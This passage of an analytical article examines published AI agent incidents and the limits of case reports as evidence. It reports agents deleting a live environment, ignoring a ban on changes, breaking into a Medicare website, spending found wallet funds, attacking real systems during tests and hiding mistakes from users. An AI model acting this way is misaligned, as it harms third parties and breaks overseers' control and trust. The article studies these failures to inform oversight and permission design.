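Suppose these are 10%, 1% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.05%. If a new model raises the middle figure to 50%, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly limited capability can stop being a reason for reassurance.

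In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

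Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Anthropic responded publicly in more detail to the November work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up research would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster.

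Smaller failures can also happen regularly even when the risk of catastrophe is low. The Medicare breach was serious enough to prompt new legislation, but it was far less severe than the kind of harm METR was assessing.

### Permission, review and judgement

Most of these failures had more than one cause.

| Case | Access that made it possible | Check that was missing or failed | What the agent did |
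|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Broader permissions than expected | Two-person approval | Deleted an environment to make a change |
| Replit | Write access to live data | Enforcement of the ban on changes | Ignored an instruction |
| Medicare | Internet access during internal work | Monitoring that could stop the breach | Broke into a website |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Details of a funded wallet online | Prompt detection | Spent money it doubted it could use |
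| Anthropic's tests | Accidental internet connection | A check that the test was isolated | Attacked real systems described as simulated |

Excess permissions most clearly explain the Kiro and Replit cases. Narrower access to live systems would have prevented both, whatever the agents decided. Neither agent needed to be able to delete live data without approval, so the limit would have done little to hinder their work.

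The Medicare case is harder to prevent this way. A research agent usually needs the internet, and this one never had permission to read those files on the portal. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to approved websites, but that would have made it less useful for research. The agent's judgement therefore matters more in this role than in one where the deployer can easily block the harmful action.

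A faster search of OpenAI's records wouldn't have prevented the breach, but it would have let Services Australia fix the weakness in June instead of September. Amazon's March incident seems closest to a simple failure of review, if an engineer did act on inaccurate information and nobody caught the mistake.

The best evidence about judgement comes from replaying an incident with different models. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic restarted the run from a point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% under similar conditions. Since the situation was much the same for all four, most of the difference must have come from the models. The attack also required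 access to the project, so an isolated test would have protected it from any of them. Amazon could settle part of its argument with the Financial Times in the same way, by giving Kiro's task and permissions to other agents and to some of its engineers.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

To estimate how often agents fail from published cases, one would need to know what share of failures companies publish and how many times agents had the chance to fail:

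$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{published cases}}{\text{share published} \times \text{relevant runs}}$$

The failure rate implied by OpenAI's 19 published cases depends on what share of failures the company published and how many relevant runs there were. If it published one in ten failures and there were a million relevant runs, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If it published every failure and there were a billion runs, the rate would be about one in 53 million. The disclosures don't rule out either number of runs. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often misalignment occurs and that its first six disclosures were not a complete account.

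The number of published cases also depends on how hard a company looks and what it discloses. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after other people had reported them. It learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it weeks later (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). A company that searches all its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. So 19 cases at OpenAI and four at Anthropic are poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous, especially since OpenAI's list includes lesser misbehaviour, such as hiding mistakes from users.

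For the same reason, a period without known incidents is weak evidence of safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in March, relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of that model had gained unauthorised access to a third party's system in January. This happened in a test rather than public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's observation. But it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months, even by the company that keeps the records.

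Case reports also make excess permission look like a more common cause of failure than it is. If an agent tries to delete a live database and the system refuses, there is no outage to report. Almost every published deletion therefore involves an agent that had permission to delete. The cases are good evidence that tighter permissions would have stopped those losses, but they can't show how often agents attempt such actions or how much useful work tighter permissions would have prevented.

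Case reports also leave out successful deployments. Kiro may have made thousands of changes without trouble before December, and engineers also cause outages. A fair comparison would count serious failures per change for agents and for people doing similar work, including failures that a reviewer caught or a permission limit blocked. Australia's planned reporting rules would make a larger share of failures public. They would be much more useful if companies also had to report how many runs they searched and how many harmful actions their safeguards blocked.
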